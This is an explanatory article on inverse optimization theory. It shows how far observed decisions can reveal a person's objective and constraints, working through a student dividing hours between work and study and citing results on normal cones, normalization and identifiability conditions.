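# What inverse optimization theory says about recovering human objectives and constraints

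## What is inverse optimization, and what does it try to recover?

Inverse optimization is a branch of applied mathematics that works backwards from decisions to the problem the decision-maker was solving. It looks for an objective (what to maximize), a set of constraints (what is allowed), or both, that would make the observed decision the best one available. Ordinary optimization starts with the objective and constraints and computes the best decision. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2025), the main survey of the field, describes uses that include inferring how truck drivers weigh fuel costs against road quality and how clinicians balance the competing goals of a radiation treatment.

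The word "inverse" comes from the natural sciences. Geophysicists cannot measure the Earth's core directly, so they infer its properties from measurements at the surface. Inverse optimization also infers hidden causes from visible effects, but the process that connects them is somebody's choice.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is the optimization problem that the analyst assumes the person solves. In its simplest, linear form the person chooses a list of quantities x so as to

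maximize θᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b.

Each entry of θ is the value to the person of one unit of the matching quantity in x, and θᵀx is the total θ1x1 + θ2x2 + … . Each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, expresses one constraint. The feasible set is the set of all decisions that satisfy every constraint. The numbers in θ, A and b are the parameters of the problem. Many authors minimize θᵀx instead of maximizing it, which is the same problem with the sign of θ reversed.

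Suppose a person has ten free hours a day to divide between paid work, x1, and study, x2, and the employer offers at most six hours of work. The person maximizes θ1x1 + θ2x2 subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 10, x1 ≤ 6, x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0. An observer sees the person choose six hours of work and four of study, or (6, 4). The observer wants to know what this choice implies about θ1 and θ2 and, if they don't know the employer's limit, whether the choice reveals that too.

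In these inverse problems, some parameters of the forward problem are unknown, and the task is to find them from observed decisions. The compatible set, which Chan and colleagues call the inverse-feasible set, contains all the parameter values under which the observed decisions are optimal. If θ makes (6, 4) optimal, so does 2θ, because doubling every value doesn't change how any two schedules compare. Setting θ = (0, 0) makes every feasible schedule optimal, because a person who values nothing has no reason to prefer one to another. Analysts usually deal with both issues by fixing the scale of θ in advance, for instance by requiring its values to add up to a set total.

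Most papers take the constraints as known and estimate the objective's parameters, θ. *Inferring linear feasible regions using inverse optimization* (Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh, 2020) instead takes the objective as given and infers the constraints. Fewer papers estimate both at once, and those cover special cases.

### How to tell whether a decision is optimal

Using only the definition, an analyst would have to compare the observed decision with every feasible alternative to check whether some θ belongs to the compatible set. Linear programming theory provides a much shorter test based on two ideas.

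A constraint is active if it holds with equality at the chosen decision, so that it stops the person from going further. At (6, 4), two constraints are active because the schedule fills all ten hours and reaches the employer's limit. The non-negativity constraints are inactive because both activities get more than zero hours.

A multiplier, or shadow price, is the gain in the objective from loosening an active constraint by one unit. There is one multiplier λᵢ for each constraint. A feasible decision is optimal exactly when someone can find multipliers that meet two conditions:

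- Dual feasibility. The value of each activity equals the total price of the constraints it presses on, and no price is negative. In symbols, Aᵀλ = θ and λ ≥ 0.
- Complementary slackness. A constraint with room to spare has a price of zero. In symbols, λᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢᵀx) = 0 for every constraint i, where aᵢᵀ is the i-th row of A.

In the example, an hour of paid work uses up one free hour and one hour of the employer's allowance, while an hour of study uses up only a free hour. If λ_time is the multiplier on the ten-hour constraint and λ_work is the multiplier on the six-hour one, the conditions reduce to θ1 = λ_time + λ_work and θ2 = λ_time, with neither multiplier negative.

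Take θ = (3, 2). The second equation gives λ_time = 2, and the first then gives λ_work = 1.

| Constraint | Room left at (6, 4) | Multiplier when θ = (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 10 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 ≤ 6 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | 6 | 0 |
| x2 ≥ 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each price is what the person would gain if that limit were one hour looser. With an eleventh free hour, the person would study, since the employer offers no more work, and would gain 2. If the employer offered a seventh hour of work, the person would move one hour from study to work and gain 3 − 2 = 1.

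We can also use the multipliers to prove that no other schedule does better. 3x1 + 2x2 equals 2(x1 + x2) + x1. For any feasible schedule, the first part cannot exceed 2 × 10 and the second cannot exceed 6, so the total cannot exceed 26, which is the value of (6, 4). The general proof is the same calculation with letters in place of numbers.

Suppose a person values study twice as much as work, so θ = (1, 2). The equations then require λ_work = −1, but the conditions don't allow negative multipliers. This person would indeed prefer ten hours of study, worth 20, to the observed choice of (6, 4), worth 14, so θ cannot be (1, 2). It could still be (5, 1), which gives multipliers of 1 and 4. Many objectives pass this test, and they form a cone whose shape depends on which constraints are active.

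Similar conditions, called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, cover curved objectives and constraints. For a smooth concave objective, the rate at which value rises with each activity replaces the fixed number θ.

### From shortest paths to a general theory

The first inverse optimization problem to attract mathematicians was about routes. *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem* (Burton and Toint, 1992) starts with traffic planners, who assume that drivers take the shortest route and estimate each road's cost to a driver in time, money or distance. The cost "in the user's mind" often differs from the planners' estimate. If planners know some of the routes that drivers actually take, they can correct their estimates so that those routes come out shortest. Burton and Toint looked for the smallest such correction, measured by the sum of squared changes. Their other example has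 no decision-maker. Seismic waves also follow the quickest path, so their arrival times at monitoring stations carry information about the rock they passed through.

Their constraints came from the definition of a shortest path, which requires the observed route to be no longer than any other route between the same two points. The number of routes, and therefore of constraints, can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so their algorithm adds a constraint only when the current estimate violates it.

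An earlier survey, Heuberger's *Inverse Combinatorial Optimization* (2004), credits Zhang and Liu with the first study of inverse linear programming. Ahuja and Orlin's *Inverse Optimization* (2001) then unified the subject. It showed that the inverse of a linear program is itself a linear program if one measures the correction to the prior estimate by either the (weighted) sum of the absolute changes or the largest of them. This follows from the two conditions above. Once the constraints and the decision are fixed, the analyst knows which constraints are active and can set the multipliers on the others to zero, which leaves only linear equations and inequalities in θ and λ.

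This convenience disappears when b is also unknown. Complementary slackness then contains products of unknown multipliers and unknown limits, and the analyst no longer knows which constraints are active. Chan and colleagues handle this with one yes-or-no variable per constraint, which makes the problem harder to solve. No algorithm can help if the data don't determine the answer.

### Exact fit and approximate fit

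All of this early work belongs to what Chan and colleagues call classical inverse optimization, in which the observed decisions must be exactly optimal under the estimated parameters. Since many parameter values usually qualify, the analyst adds a criterion for choosing among them, most often closeness to a prior guess. Suppose the observer of the working student had guessed θ = (1, 2). The nearest compatible objective, in straight-line distance, is (1.5, 1.5). The observed choice shows only that an hour of work is worth at least as much to the student as an hour of study, and the specific value of 1.5 comes from the guess.

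Real records seldom fit the model this neatly. Suppose the person's diary shows 5.5 hours of work and 4 of study. Half an hour of the day is unaccounted for, and work is half an hour from the employer's limit, so no constraint is active and every multiplier is zero. The only compatible objective is then θ = (0, 0), which would mean that the person values neither work nor study. More plausibly, the person kept the diary carelessly or chose a decent schedule without working out the best one, or the observer left out something that mattered to the person.

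Data-driven inverse optimization allows for such misfit. The analyst picks a loss, a number that grows as the observed decision departs from optimality, and chooses the θ that makes the average loss over N observations small:

minimize κh(θ) + (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, optimal decisions under θ).

The function h expresses any prior preference among parameter values, and κ ≥ 0 sets its weight. One can measure the misfit by distance or by value. Under θ = (3, 2), the diary entry is 0.5 hours from the best schedule and has a value of 24.5 instead of 26, a shortfall of 1.5. The choice of measure strongly affects whether the estimates approach the truth.

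Not all authors use "data-driven" in this sense. In *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, Gupta and Zhang (2020) use it for problems where the analyst observes decisions in several situations, with different prices or limits, rather than in one situation repeatedly. The two senses are independent, since an analyst may observe exact decisions in many situations or noisy decisions in just one, and these cases leave different things unknown.

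### Design and estimation

The same mathematics has two different uses. In design, the analyst already understands the person's problem and wants to change it so that a chosen decision becomes optimal. Ahuja and Orlin give road tolls as an example. Drivers who each minimize their own travel cost can produce traffic that is inefficient overall, and a planner can look for tolls that lead them to the efficient pattern. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes gives the lowest total toll, while minimizing the largest change keeps the highest single toll as low as possible.

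In estimation, the analyst wants to learn parameters that already exist. A large compatible set makes this harder, though it gives a designer more options. Suppose an employer knows that a worker has θ = (1, 2) and would rather study all day. Any bonus worth more than 1 per hour will bring the worker to (6, 4), so the employer can pick the cheapest. An observer who sees (6, 4) and wants to know what the worker values can't choose freely, because only one of the compatible objectives is the worker's own. Recovering human objectives and constraints is an estimation problem, so finding some compatible θ does not solve it.

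People also make decisions in sequence, where each choice affects the next. A state describes the situation at a given moment, an action is what the person does in it, and a reward is the value the person gets from taking that action in that state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from a policy or from records of behaviour.

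### Three aims

Someone using inverse optimization may want to predict the next decision, learn the objective, or learn the constraints. These goals require different amounts of information.

Prediction often requires the least knowledge of θ. If the working student faces the same day again, every θ that makes (6, 4) the single best schedule gives the same forecast, so the observer does not need to know which θ is right. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, prove a version of this for noisy data. When the best decision is a corner of the feasible set, as (6, 4) is, the probability that their method finds it approaches one as noisy observations of that decision accumulate. The added observations do not shrink the set of objectives compatible with that corner.

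Predicting decisions in new situations requires more varied data, but still not full knowledge of θ. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) cites a bound that Fatemi and colleagues proved the same year. It applies when the observed decisions are noiseless, each is the only optimal one in its situation, and new situations are drawn from the same source as the observed ones. Under these conditions, the probability that the truly best decision in a new situation is not optimal under the learned θ is at most of order d/N, where d is the number of values in θ and N is the number of observations.

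We need to know the objective when the values themselves change. Suppose a pay cut lowers the value of an hour's work by 2. A student with θ = (3, 2) now has θ = (1, 2) and switches to ten hours of study, while a student with θ = (5, 1) now has θ = (3, 1) and keeps the same schedule. Both chose (6, 4) before the cut, so we couldn't have told them apart by observing any number of identical days.

Knowing the constraints helps an observer predict what the student will do when one of them changes. An observer who doesn't know about the employer's six-hour limit can explain (6, 4) by supposing that the student values work and study equally and happened to choose that split. With knowledge of the limit, the observer can instead suppose that the student prefers work but can't do more than six hours of it. If the employer then lifts the limit, the student might stay at (6, 4) under the first explanation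 but would work ten hours under the second.

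## How much does one optimal decision reveal about the objective?

If the objective is linear, we can build the cone of objectives that fit one optimal decision from the active constraints. The normal of each constraint aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ is the vector aᵢ, which is perpendicular to the constraint's boundary and points out of the feasible set. A feasible decision x is optimal exactly when θ is a sum of the active constraints' normals, each multiplied by a number λᵢ ≥ 0. The set of all such sums is called the normal cone at x, and it is the compatible set for that decision.

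Ahmadi and colleagues prove this in two steps. First suppose that θ is such a sum, and let y be any other feasible decision. Then θᵀ(x − y) equals the sum of λᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢᵀy) over the active constraints, which can't be negative because y satisfies all of them. So y is no better than x. Now suppose that θ lies outside the cone. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, there is a direction d that violates none of the active constraints but raises the objective. A short enough step along d stays feasible, so x wasn't optimal. For a student with θ = (1, 2) who is at (6, 4), one such direction is (−1, 1). Moving an hour from work to study keeps the day at ten hours and raises the objective by 1.

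### The cone in the working student's case

At (6, 4) the active constraints are the ten-hour day, with normal (1, 1), and the employer's limit, with normal (1, 0). Their multipliers are θ2 and θ1 − θ2, as before, and neither can be negative, so 0 ≤ θ2 ≤ θ1. If the objective is nonzero, the ratio θ2/θ1 is between 0 and 1. To this student, an hour of study may be worth anything from nothing to as much as an hour of work.

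To see how much information that is, we can compare (6, 4) with the other corners of the feasible set.

| Schedule (work, study) | Objectives that make it optimal | Angle of the cone |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 0 ≤ θ2 ≤ θ1 | 45° |
| (0, 10) | θ2 ≥ 0 and θ1 ≤ θ2 | 135° |
| (0, 0) | θ1 ≤ 0 and θ2 ≤ 0 | 90° |
| (6, 0) | θ1 ≥ 0 and θ2 ≤ 0 | 90° |

The four cones fill the whole plane and overlap only along their edges, so seeing (6, 4) rules out seven eighths of all possible directions for θ. Most of those directions describe a student who dislikes work, study or both. An observer who already assumes that the student values both activities expects either (6, 4) or (0, 10), and learns from the choice only whether the student values an hour of work at least as much as an hour of study.

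### Why a unique decision leaves many objectives

One decision can reveal the exact ratio of the weights in a linear objective. Suppose the student chose three hours of work and seven of study. Only the ten-hour constraint is active at (3, 7), so θ must be a multiple of (1, 1). But a student with θ = (1, 1) is indifferent among schedules that use all ten hours and include at most six of work, so the model doesn't explain why they chose (3, 7).

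Ahmadi and colleagues prove that such cases are exceptional. If the feasible set is a bounded polyhedron, meaning it has finite size and flat sides, and θ is drawn at random from a distribution with a density, then with probability one there is a single best decision and it is a vertex, or corner. This is because two vertices can tie only if θ is perpendicular to the line between them. The objectives that produce a tie for any one pair of vertices form a flat sheet with no volume, and there are only finitely many pairs. In the student's case, (6, 4) and (0, 10) tie only if θ1 and θ2 are exactly equal.

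At a vertex, the normal cone has full dimension. In the plane it is a wedge instead of a single ray, and with n activities it contains a small ball of objectives. The decision x is the only optimal one exactly when θ lies in the interior of the cone. In that case, we can change each value of θ slightly, in any direction, without changing the decision. So if a person with a linear objective over at least two activities has only one optimal decision, that decision can't reveal their exact objective.

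The density assumption excludes people who value two things exactly equally, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For example, someone who cares only about income and has two employers paying the same hourly wage is indifferent about how to split their hours.

Observing the same decision again does not narrow down the objective. The cone depends only on which constraints are active at (6, 4), so a hundred identical days all give the same cone. Only a change in the situation can produce a different one. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) notes that when a person with fixed preferences makes decisions under distinct conditions, θ must lie in the intersection of the separate sets.

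If the records are noisy, repeated observations help the observer work out what the decision was. Ahmadi and colleagues simulated this with random linear problems of 10, 20 and 50 variables and between 10 and 10,000 noisy observations of one decision. In every batch that finished, the objective their method returned made the true decision optimal in 95–100% of the problems, but it otherwise had little in common with the true objective. The median cosine between the two was between 0.07 and 0.23, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and more observations did not raise it. Their method returns the normal of one active constraint, which is an edge of the cone, and the true θ can be far from that edge.

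### Zero, scale and other trivial ambiguities

The zero objective and positive rescaling leave some ambiguity whatever the person does. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (Bodur, Chan and Zhu, 2020) points out that the zero objective always fits. The set of compatible objectives is therefore never empty, and finding a member of it proves nothing by itself. Positive rescaling never changes the decision, so an observer can't tell from the choice how strongly the student feels, or whether one student cares more about work than another does.

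Rescaling the objective is one of many changes that don't affect a person's choices. If g is any strictly increasing function, maximizing g(θᵀx) leads to the same choices as maximizing θᵀx, because g preserves the order of the alternatives. Examples include squaring a positive total, taking its logarithm and adding a constant. Considering only linear objectives excludes most of these transformations, and it also excludes objectives that rank the schedules differently. For example, (6, 4) is the best schedule for someone who wants exactly six hours of work and four of study and dislikes any departure from that. Without some assumption about the form of the objective, we can infer from the observation only that no feasible schedule ranks above (6, 4).

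The usual remedy is normalization, which means fixing the scale of θ in advance. Analysts can fix the total of its values, set one value to 1, or give θ a length of 1. Normalizing is harmless as long as the analyst reports the whole compatible set and the normalization keeps one θ for every direction the true θ might have.

Some normalizations also rule out objectives that differ by more than scale. Suppose the student works six hours and spends the other four doing nothing, so that the observed schedule is (6, 0). The compatible objectives have θ1 ≥ 0 and θ2 ≤ 0, which covers everything from indifference to hatred of study. If the analyst uses the common simplex normalization, which requires both values to be non-negative and sum to 1, only θ = (1, 0) remains. This answer is unique only because the analyst assumed that nobody dislikes studying. Ahmadi and colleagues give a similar example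 and work out exactly when this happens. Requiring θ to have length 1 instead doesn't restrict the signs, and it leaves infinitely many compatible objectives at any vertex in two or more dimensions.

The other normalizations also exclude some objectives. Setting θ1 = 1 fails if the person places no value on the first activity. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (Molloy, Ford and Perez, 2020) uses this normalization and suggests reordering the terms by trial and error if the first has zero weight. In *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026), the unknown is a matrix, and the analyst solves the problem twice, once with its entries summing to at least 1 and once with the sum at most −1. This allows a positive or negative sum but excludes any matrix whose entries sum to zero.

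A normalization can also affect the answer when the analyst picks one objective from the set. For example, an analyst who takes the middle of the student's cone as the estimate gets a different result from the same data under each of three normalizations. If the values must sum to 1, the compatible range runs from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and its midpoint (0.75, 0.25) makes an hour of study worth a third of an hour of work. If θ1 = 1, the midpoint is (1, 0.5), and study is worth half as much as work. If θ lies on the unit circle, the midpoint of the arc makes study worth about 0.41 times as much as work.

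The scale of θ also matters when the data are imperfect. The diary entry of 5.5 hours of work and 4 of study has a shortfall of 1.5 under θ = (3, 2) but only 0.15 under (0.3, 0.2). An analyst who minimizes the shortfall without fixing the scale can drive it to zero by shrinking θ. Fixing the scale prevents this but excludes θ = 0, the only objective that fits the diary entry exactly. In an earlier paper on measuring fit, Chan and colleagues prove that the classical inverse problem then has no solution for any decision strictly inside the feasible set, however close it is to the boundary. Allowing approximate optimality restores a solution but can't resolve the ambiguity at a vertex, because every objective that makes the vertex exactly optimal also makes it approximately optimal.

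### Curved objectives can reveal more

A curved objective can have its best point in the middle of the feasible set, and such a decision may identify the objective exactly. Suppose a person is choosing where to live along a ten-kilometre road, with their workplace at kilometre 0 and their parents at kilometre 10. They want to be near both and minimize

θ1x² + θ2(x − 10)²,

where x is the location of the home and neither weight is negative. (This example is a minimization.) They choose x = 3, and nothing prevented them from living elsewhere on the road.

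At an unconstrained minimum the slope is zero, so 2θ1 · 3 + 2θ2 · (3 − 10) = 0, or 3θ1 = 7θ2. If the weights sum to 1, then θ2 = 0.3. In general the best location is 10θ2, so one observation gives the exact weight on being near the parents.

Suppose a planning rule forbids homes within three kilometres of the workplace, so x ≥ 3. If the person still chooses x = 3, the slope there only has to be non-negative, rather than zero, so that moving further from work would not help. This means 3θ1 ≥ 7θ2, or θ2 ≤ 0.3. The person might have chosen kilometre 3 even without the rule, or might not care about seeing their parents and want to live next door to the office.

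With weights that sum to 1, the slope at x = 3 is 6 − 20θ2, and the multiplier on the rule equals this slope. The multiplier is 4 if θ2 = 0.1 and zero if θ2 = 0.3. The observer has one equation with two unknowns, θ2 and the multiplier, so a larger multiplier can offset any drop in θ2.

The exact weights recovered from the free choice depend heavily on the assumed curve. If fourth powers replace the squares, the same choice of x = 3 gives 27θ1 = 343θ2, so θ2 falls from 0.3 to about 0.07. Both models fit the decision perfectly, so the observation identifies the weights only within the family of objectives the analyst has already chosen.

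### The rank condition

The same reasoning works with more activities and more motives. The objective is now a weighted sum of p known functions of a decision with n components, with weights θ. The gradients (lists of slopes) of these functions at the observed decision form the columns of a matrix Φ. If no constraint is active, the weights must satisfy Φθ = 0. They are unique up to scale exactly when Φ has rank p − 1, meaning that p − 1 of these equations are independent. In the road example, p = 2 and Φ is the single row (6, −14), which has rank 1, so the weights are unique up to scale.

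For a decision with one active constraint and a strictly positive multiplier, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the weights are unique up to scale exactly when Φ has rank p. The required rank is one higher than before because one equation is needed to determine the multiplier. A single row can't have rank 2, so the decision doesn't determine the weights when the planning rule is active.

By the same count, k independent active constraints with positive multipliers leave at most n − k equations for the p − 1 unknown ratios between weights. Suppose someone can live anywhere on a plain and minimizes a weighted sum of squared distances to three places that don't lie on a line. Their choice reveals both ratios between the weights, because there are two equations. With a fourth place, there are three unknown ratios but still only two equations. If there are only three places but a riverbank stops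 the person from moving closer to one of them, one equation remains for the two ratios. For the working student's linear objective, n = p = 2 and k = 2 at (6, 4), so no equations remain and the observer has only inequalities.

### Binding constraints hide objectives

We can also ask whether slightly different weights would have changed the decision. In the road example, raising θ2 by 0.01 moves a freely chosen home by 100 metres. If the rule is binding with a positive multiplier, a small enough change in θ2 doesn't move the home at all. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, prove a related theorem for decisions that unfold over time under upper and lower limits. If the behaviour varies smoothly with the weights, and every small change in the weights alters the part of the behaviour that the observer can see, then no other weights nearby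 produce the same observed behaviour.

A simulation by Molloy and colleagues shows that limits on the controls can delay recovery of the objective from a single record. A controller kept an aircraft's pitch steady by minimizing a weighted sum of squares with five weights, and an observer tried to recover the weights from the aircraft's motion and control settings. The controls were at their limits from step 6 to step 33, and the method recovered the correct weights only from step 35 onwards. When the researchers tightened the limits, the controls stayed at them for longer and recovery took longer.

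Their method adds an equation to its rank test only when the controls are strictly within their limits. This discards some information, because a decision at a limit still gives an inequality, like θ2 ≤ 0.3 in the road example. But people with very different objectives can satisfy the same inequality. If a contract fixes someone's hours at 40, we can't infer from those hours whether they love the job or barely tolerate it.

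### Whole-number choices

Many decisions are indivisible, such as whether to take a job or how many cars to buy. The multiplier test generally fails for these decisions because the best whole-number choice often lies inside the region that the linear constraints describe. In *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, Elhedhli and Okur (2025) therefore treat the decision as an interior point that need not satisfy complementary slackness.

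The compatible set is still a cone, but the observer has to find it by comparing the decision x with feasible alternatives. Each alternative y gives the inequality θᵀx ≥ θᵀy. Bodur and colleagues show that a few well-chosen alternatives can be enough, and that these alternatives can lie close to x. In one of their examples, the feasible set has seven corner points, and comparisons with two points determine the cone.

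Suppose the working student's employer offers only a four-hour shift, which the student can accept or refuse, and the student chooses four hours of work and six of study. Comparing (4, 6) with (0, 10) gives θ1 ≥ θ2, and comparing it with (4, 5) gives θ2 ≥ 0. No other alternative restricts θ further, so the cone is the same 45-degree wedge as before. An observer who doesn't know about the fixed shift and treats hours as divisible would conclude that the student values work and study equally, because only the ten-hour constraint is active at (4, 6).

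## When do decisions in several situations determine the objective?

When a person with a fixed objective makes decisions in several situations, θ lies in the intersection of the compatible sets. Each new situation either shrinks that intersection or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the working student has a different job on Saturdays. Each paid hour requires an hour of unpaid preparation, and the employer offers at most four paid hours. If the student neither likes nor dislikes preparing, Saturday's constraints are 2x1 + x2 ≤ 10 and x1 ≤ 4, with both activities non-negative as before. Each paid hour now takes up two hours that could be spent studying.

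We know from the weekday choice of (6, 4) that θ2/θ1 is between 0 and 1. If the student chooses (4, 2) on Saturday, the two active constraints have normals (2, 1) and (1, 0). Their multipliers are θ2 and θ1 − 2θ2, and neither can be negative, so θ2/θ1 is at most 1/2 and the range narrows to [0, 1/2]. If the student chooses (0, 10) instead, the range narrows to [1/2, 1].

Students with θ = (3, 2) and θ = (5, 1) both choose (6, 4) on weekdays. On Saturday, the first studies all day, which gives 20 compared with 16 from (4, 2), while the second chooses (4, 2), which gives 22 compared with 10 from studying all day.

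Decisions in several situations can also contradict the model, although a single decision at a corner can't, because every corner is optimal for some nonzero objective. If a student chose (0, 10) on a weekday and (4, 2) on a Saturday, θ would have to satisfy θ2 ≥ θ1, θ1 ≥ 2θ2 and θ2 ≥ 0, and only θ = (0, 0) does. In *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, Gupta and Zhang treat such a contradiction as a sign that noise made them estimate the wrong corner in at least one situation, and they then re-estimate all the corners jointly.

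### Trade-offs that halve the range

If each paid hour takes k hours out of the day, the student works when θ2/θ1 is below 1/k and studies all day when it is above 1/k. An observer who controls k can set 1/k to the midpoint of the range of ratios still possible, so either choice halves that range. The table follows a student with θ = (3, 2), whose true ratio is about 0.667. The limit on paid work is six hours on the first day and four on the others.

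| Day | Hours used per paid hour (k) | Student's choice | Remaining range of θ2/θ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | works six hours | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | studies all day | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 4/3 | works four hours | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 8/5 | studies all day | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 16/11 | works four hours | 0.625 to 0.6875 |

Ten more days chosen this way would cut the width of the range from 0.0625 to about 0.00006. With d activities there are d − 1 ratios to find. An observer who can restrict the student to two activities at a time can halve the range for each ratio in turn, so the number of days needed is proportional to d − 1.

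However, a finite number of situations never shrinks the range to a single point. We can change θ slightly without leaving the cone of a uniquely optimal decision, or the intersection of any finite number of such cones. For a linear objective, we can therefore get as close as we like to θ by adding situations, but only infinitely many different situations can determine it exactly.

Random variation also works, but more slowly. Suppose each day's break-even ratio 1/k is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After N days, the remaining range runs from the nearest break-even ratio below the true value to the nearest one above it, and its expected width is about 2/(N + 1). A hundred random days leave an average width of about 0.02, while six halvings leave about 0.016.

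Gupta and Zhang designed a method for choosing situations when there are too many activities to do this by hand. It draws an objective at random from the current compatible set and uses it to predict which constraints would be active in each candidate situation. It then measures how far the current set extends outside each candidate's predicted cone and picks the candidate with the greatest distance. They tested the method on simulated customers with a fixed budget and changing prices. In all three cases, fewer than 50 price lists chosen by the method predicted purchases as accurately as 100 random ones.

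### Which changes are informative

A new situation can narrow the compatible set only if two objectives in the set lead to different decisions there, and observers learn most from situations where they are least able to predict the decision. Once we know that the student's ratio is between 0.5 and 1, for example, a day with k = 4 adds nothing, because a student with any ratio in that range will study.

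Changing a constraint that is inactive both before and after the change also tells us nothing new about the objective. Suppose the student studies all day and the employer raises the limit on paid work from four hours to five. The student could already have moved a little way towards any newly allowed schedule and chose not to, so we already knew they would reject those schedules.

When choices are indivisible, by contrast, a person may have no slightly different option to reject. The student who accepted a four-hour shift chose (4, 6), which showed that θ2/θ1 is between 0 and 1. Suppose the employer adds a five-hour shift that includes no study time and requires an hour and a half of travel, so the new option is (5, 3.5). If the student still takes the four-hour shift, then 4θ1 + 6θ2 ≥ 5θ1 + 3.5θ2, and the ratio must be at least 0.4.

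For a linear objective, it also matters whether the change affects the limits, b, or the rates of exchange in A. Suppose a book costs £2 and a magazine £1, and a customer who can buy fractions of each spends their first pounds on the book. The book must be worth at least twice as much to them as the magazine. Changing only the budget would reveal nothing more about this ratio. But if the price of the book rises to £3 and the customer switches to the magazine, the book must be worth between two and three times as much. Raising both prices and the budget by the same percentage would add no information, since the customer could afford exactly the same things.

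More generally, changing b can change only which constraints are active, not their normals, and m constraints allow only finitely many combinations. The observer therefore sees only finitely many different cones, however often b changes, and their intersection still has full dimension except for special objectives such as θ = (1, 1). We can keep narrowing down a linear objective only if the rates vary.

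Changes to b can be enough to determine a curved objective. In the minimization example of the home on a ten-kilometre road, suppose the weight on being near the parents is θ2 = 0.1. The person would like to live at kilometre 1, but the planning rule keeps them at kilometre 3, so we learn only that θ2 ≤ 0.3. If the council relaxes the rule to half a kilometre, they move to kilometre 1, and we learn that θ2 is exactly 0.1.

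Known payments can give us the scale of a person's values as well as their ratio. Suppose a student prefers study to work on an ordinary weekday and switches only when the employer adds a bonus of £3 an hour. If the student values each extra pound equally, an hour of study is worth £3 more to them than an hour of work without the bonus. Changes in k could give the ratio of the two values, and the ratio and the difference together give both values in pounds.

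### A condition for identifiability

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, state a general condition under which varied situations determine θ. Let u stand for the features of the situation that the observer knows, such as prices or the hours used per paid hour. The condition says that there is a unique true value θ₀ in the set of allowed parameters such that:

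- The recorded decision equals an optimal decision under θ₀ plus an error. The error has mean zero and finite variance, and it is independent of u and of the optimal decision.
- For every other allowed θ, there are situations in which its optimal decisions are a positive distance from those under θ₀, and such situations occur with positive probability.
- For every allowed θ, the probability of a situation with more than one optimal decision is zero.

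The requirement on errors concerns decision-space noise, which enters after the person has optimized. A diary whose entries are sometimes half an hour too high and sometimes half an hour too low can satisfy it. A time sheet that can't record more than six hours does not, because on a day when the student works six hours, any error must be downwards.

The requirement that different parameters lead to different decisions is the one that needs varied situations. If only weekdays and Saturdays occur, ratios of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same choices on both, so the analyst can't tell them apart however many weeks are observed. If k varies continuously over all values above 1, any two different ratios between 0 and 1 have a positive probability of a day whose break-even ratio falls between them. The analyst must still fix the scale of θ.

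Ties must be ruled out for wrong parameters as well as the true one, because a wrong parameter that makes many decisions optimal, such as θ = (1, 1) on a weekday or θ = (0, 0) on any day, can still fit the observed decisions. Aswani and colleagues note that ties have probability zero if the forward problem is strictly convex, or if it is a linear program whose coefficients come from a continuous distribution. In the student's case, the coefficient k has to vary, because randomly changing only the length of the day would still leave a student with θ = (1, 1) indifferent every weekday.

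They also give a small example of how variation can undo the effect of a binding limit. Suppose a person chooses a heater setting x to minimize (x − θ)² subject to x ≤ 1, where the preferred setting θ is between 0 and 2. If we see x = 1, θ could be anything from 1 to 2. Now suppose the weather changes the preferred setting to θ + u, so the person minimizes (x − θ − u)². On a mild day with u = −1, the preferred setting is θ − 1, which never exceeds 1, so the person can choose it exactly. Without noise in the observations, one such day is enough to determine θ. The condition holds as long as days at least this mild have positive probability.

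Babier, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation*, explain why the condition fails when an observer has many decisions from one fixed linear problem. Because u never varies, a wrong θ would have to lead to a different decision in that single situation. Their counterexample is a square. Whatever the true objective, its best corner is also optimal for another objective, the normal of a side containing that corner. That second objective makes every point on the side optimal, so ties occur with certainty instead of with probability zero. The requirement on errors was also doubtful in their application, where the "decisions" were eight computer predictions of the radiation dose for one patient, and nothing guaranteed that their errors would average to zero.

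The condition tells us whether the data contain the answer, not whether a particular estimator will find it.

### A planner seen only through first actions

With a curved objective and no binding limits, each decision gives equations instead of inequalities, and a few situations may provide everything an observer can learn. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) proves results of this kind for receding-horizon control, in which a planner works out the best sequence of actions for the next T steps, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the resulting state. The observer sees each state and the action taken there, but never the rest of the plan.

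The planner minimizes a cost with quadratic and possibly linear terms in the states and actions. The next state is a known linear function of the current state and action, and the states and actions are unconstrained. The best first action in state s is then Ms + c, where the matrix M and the vector c depend on the cost weights and on T. If a state consists of n numbers and an action of m numbers, M has mn entries and c has m.

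First actions can therefore reveal at most m(n + 1) numbers about the objective. If the cost has more unknown weights than that, the observer can't identify them all, however many actions it sees. For example, if states and actions are single numbers, plotting the actions against the states gives a straight line, whose slope and intercept can't determine three unknown weights. Without linear terms, c is zero and the maximum falls to mn. K observations also can't determine more than Km weights, since each observation provides only m numbers.

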